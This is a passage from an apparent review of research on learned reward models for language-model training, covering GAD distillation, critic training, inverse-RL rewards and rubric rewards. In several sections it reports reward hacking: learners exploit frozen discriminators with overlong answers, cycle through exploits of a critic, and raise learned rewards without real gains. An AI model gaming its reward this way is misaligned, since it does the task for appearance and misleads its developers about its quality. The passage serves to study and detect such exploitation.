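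On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the learner's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then to 6.60. SPIN, starting from the same model, rose to 6.16 in its first round and fell to 3.29 in its second. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, so their settings may partly explain the difference.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-measured surface feature. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Their method, GAD, is a version of Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation in which the discriminator compares two answers to the same prompt.

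When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator and trained a learner against it, the learner began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator on the learner's latest answers, training remained stable for thousands of steps, and they report no sign of the learner exploiting the reward. Their measurements of average length are less reassuring. GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 tokens on the main test prompts.

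| Learner | Before training | After copying GPT-5-Chat's answers | After GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Updating the discriminator prevented runaway length but did not make the learners match the teacher's length. All five began close to it and moved away. On three other sets of prompts, they already wrote more than the teacher before GAD, which shortened their answers in only two of 15 cases. The figures also come from versions of each model that Ye and colleagues selected partly because their answers had an acceptable length.

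The extra length also makes the quality scores harder to interpret. The 14-billion-parameter learner scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7, but the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, included rating the "level of detail", which may favour longer answers. People also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons, though they may like longer answers too. Repeating the teacher's phrases, however, doesn't explain GAD's advantage, because a model trained simply to copy the teacher's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD model did, yet scored lower.

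The learners drifted even though a discriminator that can recognise the teacher should be able to notice answers that are a third too long. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a weakness in GAD that may help to explain this. GAD trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the learner's, but improves the learner by comparing the learner's own answers with each other. Training the discriminator on the first comparison doesn't ensure that it does the second well.

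Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2, and the learner has written one good answer and one bad one. If the discriminator gives them 1 and −1, its average loss is 0.18. If it gives both 0, its loss is 0.13. For any fixed average score, the loss is lowest when all the learner's answers score the same. In a full training run, Cui and colleagues found that the spread of scores within a group of eight answers was less than a quarter of the overall spread in about 15 per cent of groups. When the scores are this close, small errors in the discriminator can determine which answer training reinforces. They added a penalty that forces the scores apart, which reduced the share to under 2 per cent but does not ensure that the differences reflect the quality of the answers.

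### Reasoning models trained on expert answers

In mathematics, researchers can check the learned reward by testing whether an answer is correct. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model as both learner and critic. The learner answers a question, and the critic sees that answer beside an expert's and has to identify the expert's or declare a tie.

In one task, a model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Training with a learned critic gave 54.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.7 per cent for copying expert answers and 57.7 per cent for training with a program that checks the arithmetic. The critic also fell short of a checker on harder mathematics, where the largest model reached 57.5 per cent with the critic and 66.2 per cent with a checker.

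The learner also produced answers that exploited the critic's errors. When the critic trained only on recent answers, the learner cycled through a fixed set of exploits, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. After about 300 steps, the critic's results swung widely, and it eventually rated everything a tie. Cai and colleagues fixed this by drawing half of the critic's examples from all past answers. With this change, the smallest learner's accuracy on the harder mathematics was 41.3 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent without it and 35.7 per cent from copying. Iteration helped only when the critic kept training on old answers as negatives, for the same reason as in the example of the robot that alternated between crossing the hazard and staying at the start.

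Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels to make the reward model less likely to learn style. They labeled a learner's solution positive if its final answer matched the expert's. The negatives were the learner's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with errors inserted. Both sets therefore contained text from the expert and the learner, so authorship alone could not separate them.

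The best version of their method beat copying in seven of nine combinations of model and task. They also changed one number or operation in correct solutions, which barely affects style, to test whether the reward responds to mistakes. With one model, the largest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the error 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent by chance. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a learned reward measures more than style, although the reward was also trained on inserted errors.

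A reward that can locate errors may still work poorly for training. One model's accuracy on school mathematics was 38.4 per cent when Fanconi and colleagues scored every token, and 85.8 per cent when they scored only the last one. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, which they could see only because they had the correct answers.

### Written criteria

Some researchers instead have a language model write the criteria down as a *rubric*, a list with items such as "answers the question directly" and "gives a source for each figure". *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) generate rubrics by contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one. A model then judges the two answers using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model doesn't pick the preferred answer.

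This filter has the same weakness as a perfect fit to expert and random trajectories. If the preferred answer is longer, the criterion "gives more detail" reproduces the preference whether or not detail was the reason for it. If the preferred answer is longer in 70 per cent of pairs, a criterion that rewards length will match the preference in a single pair 70 per cent of the time, but in all ten of ten unrelated pairs only about 3 per cent of the time. Rubrics for individual prompts are often checked against only one pair.

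*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) goes beyond filtering and trains both the rubric writer and the judge, rewarding them for predicting the preferred answer. More training improves agreement with the labels, but the reward gives no incentive to remove a criterion about length or layout that helps predict them.

Two other papers add checks. *C2* (2026) trains the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to ignore the misleading ones when deciding. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns supportive conversation, notes that a rubric can favour the right answer while giving weight to the wrong qualities. Its training therefore also rewards the rubric writer for giving the highest weight to the type of support that the preferred answer uses most. This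 corrects the rubric's emphasis, but someone must first list and count the types of support.

### Where the parallel with formulas breaks

For some text tasks, a program can check an answer without knowing who wrote it. The expression 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) equals 24 whether an expert or the learner wrote it. A developer with such a program can remove correct answers from the negatives, which the refinement loop for formulas cannot do by itself. Fanconi and colleagues' comparison of final answers partly serves this purpose, so their method relies on more than the contrast between expert and learner. No similar check exists for poetry, so Cai and colleagues had to use GPT-5 as the judge. Their learner won 25 per cent of comparisons with published poems, but the training rewards oscillated, and it is hard to tell whether the critic was learning about poetry or only adapting to the learner's latest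 way of fooling it.

The other difference is that a learned reward for text is usually a neural network, so an engineer can't read through it to look for a missing clause. Cai and colleagues' critic explains its verdicts in words, but the researchers found it hard to extract a short, stable set of criteria from those explanations. The critic could prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

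Rubrics are easier to read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward based on weighted rubric items, so a developer can see how much each one counts. The paper deliberately varies its candidate answers in the qualities the rubric covers, because repeated sampling from one model often produces little variation. But the meaning of a rubric item such as "explains the reasoning clearly" depends on the model that applies it, whereas a temporal logic formula gives the same verdict whichever program evaluates it. Reward code like GRACE's avoids this problem, but only for qualities that someone can express in code.

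Developers can still test a reward they cannot read directly by changing one feature of an answer at a time. They can pad a good answer with repetition, remove its headings, rewrite it in another style or insert a factual error, then see whether the score changes. If the score rises with the padding and does not fall with the error, the reward is based on the wrong criterion, even if it separates the demonstrations from the learner's answers well.
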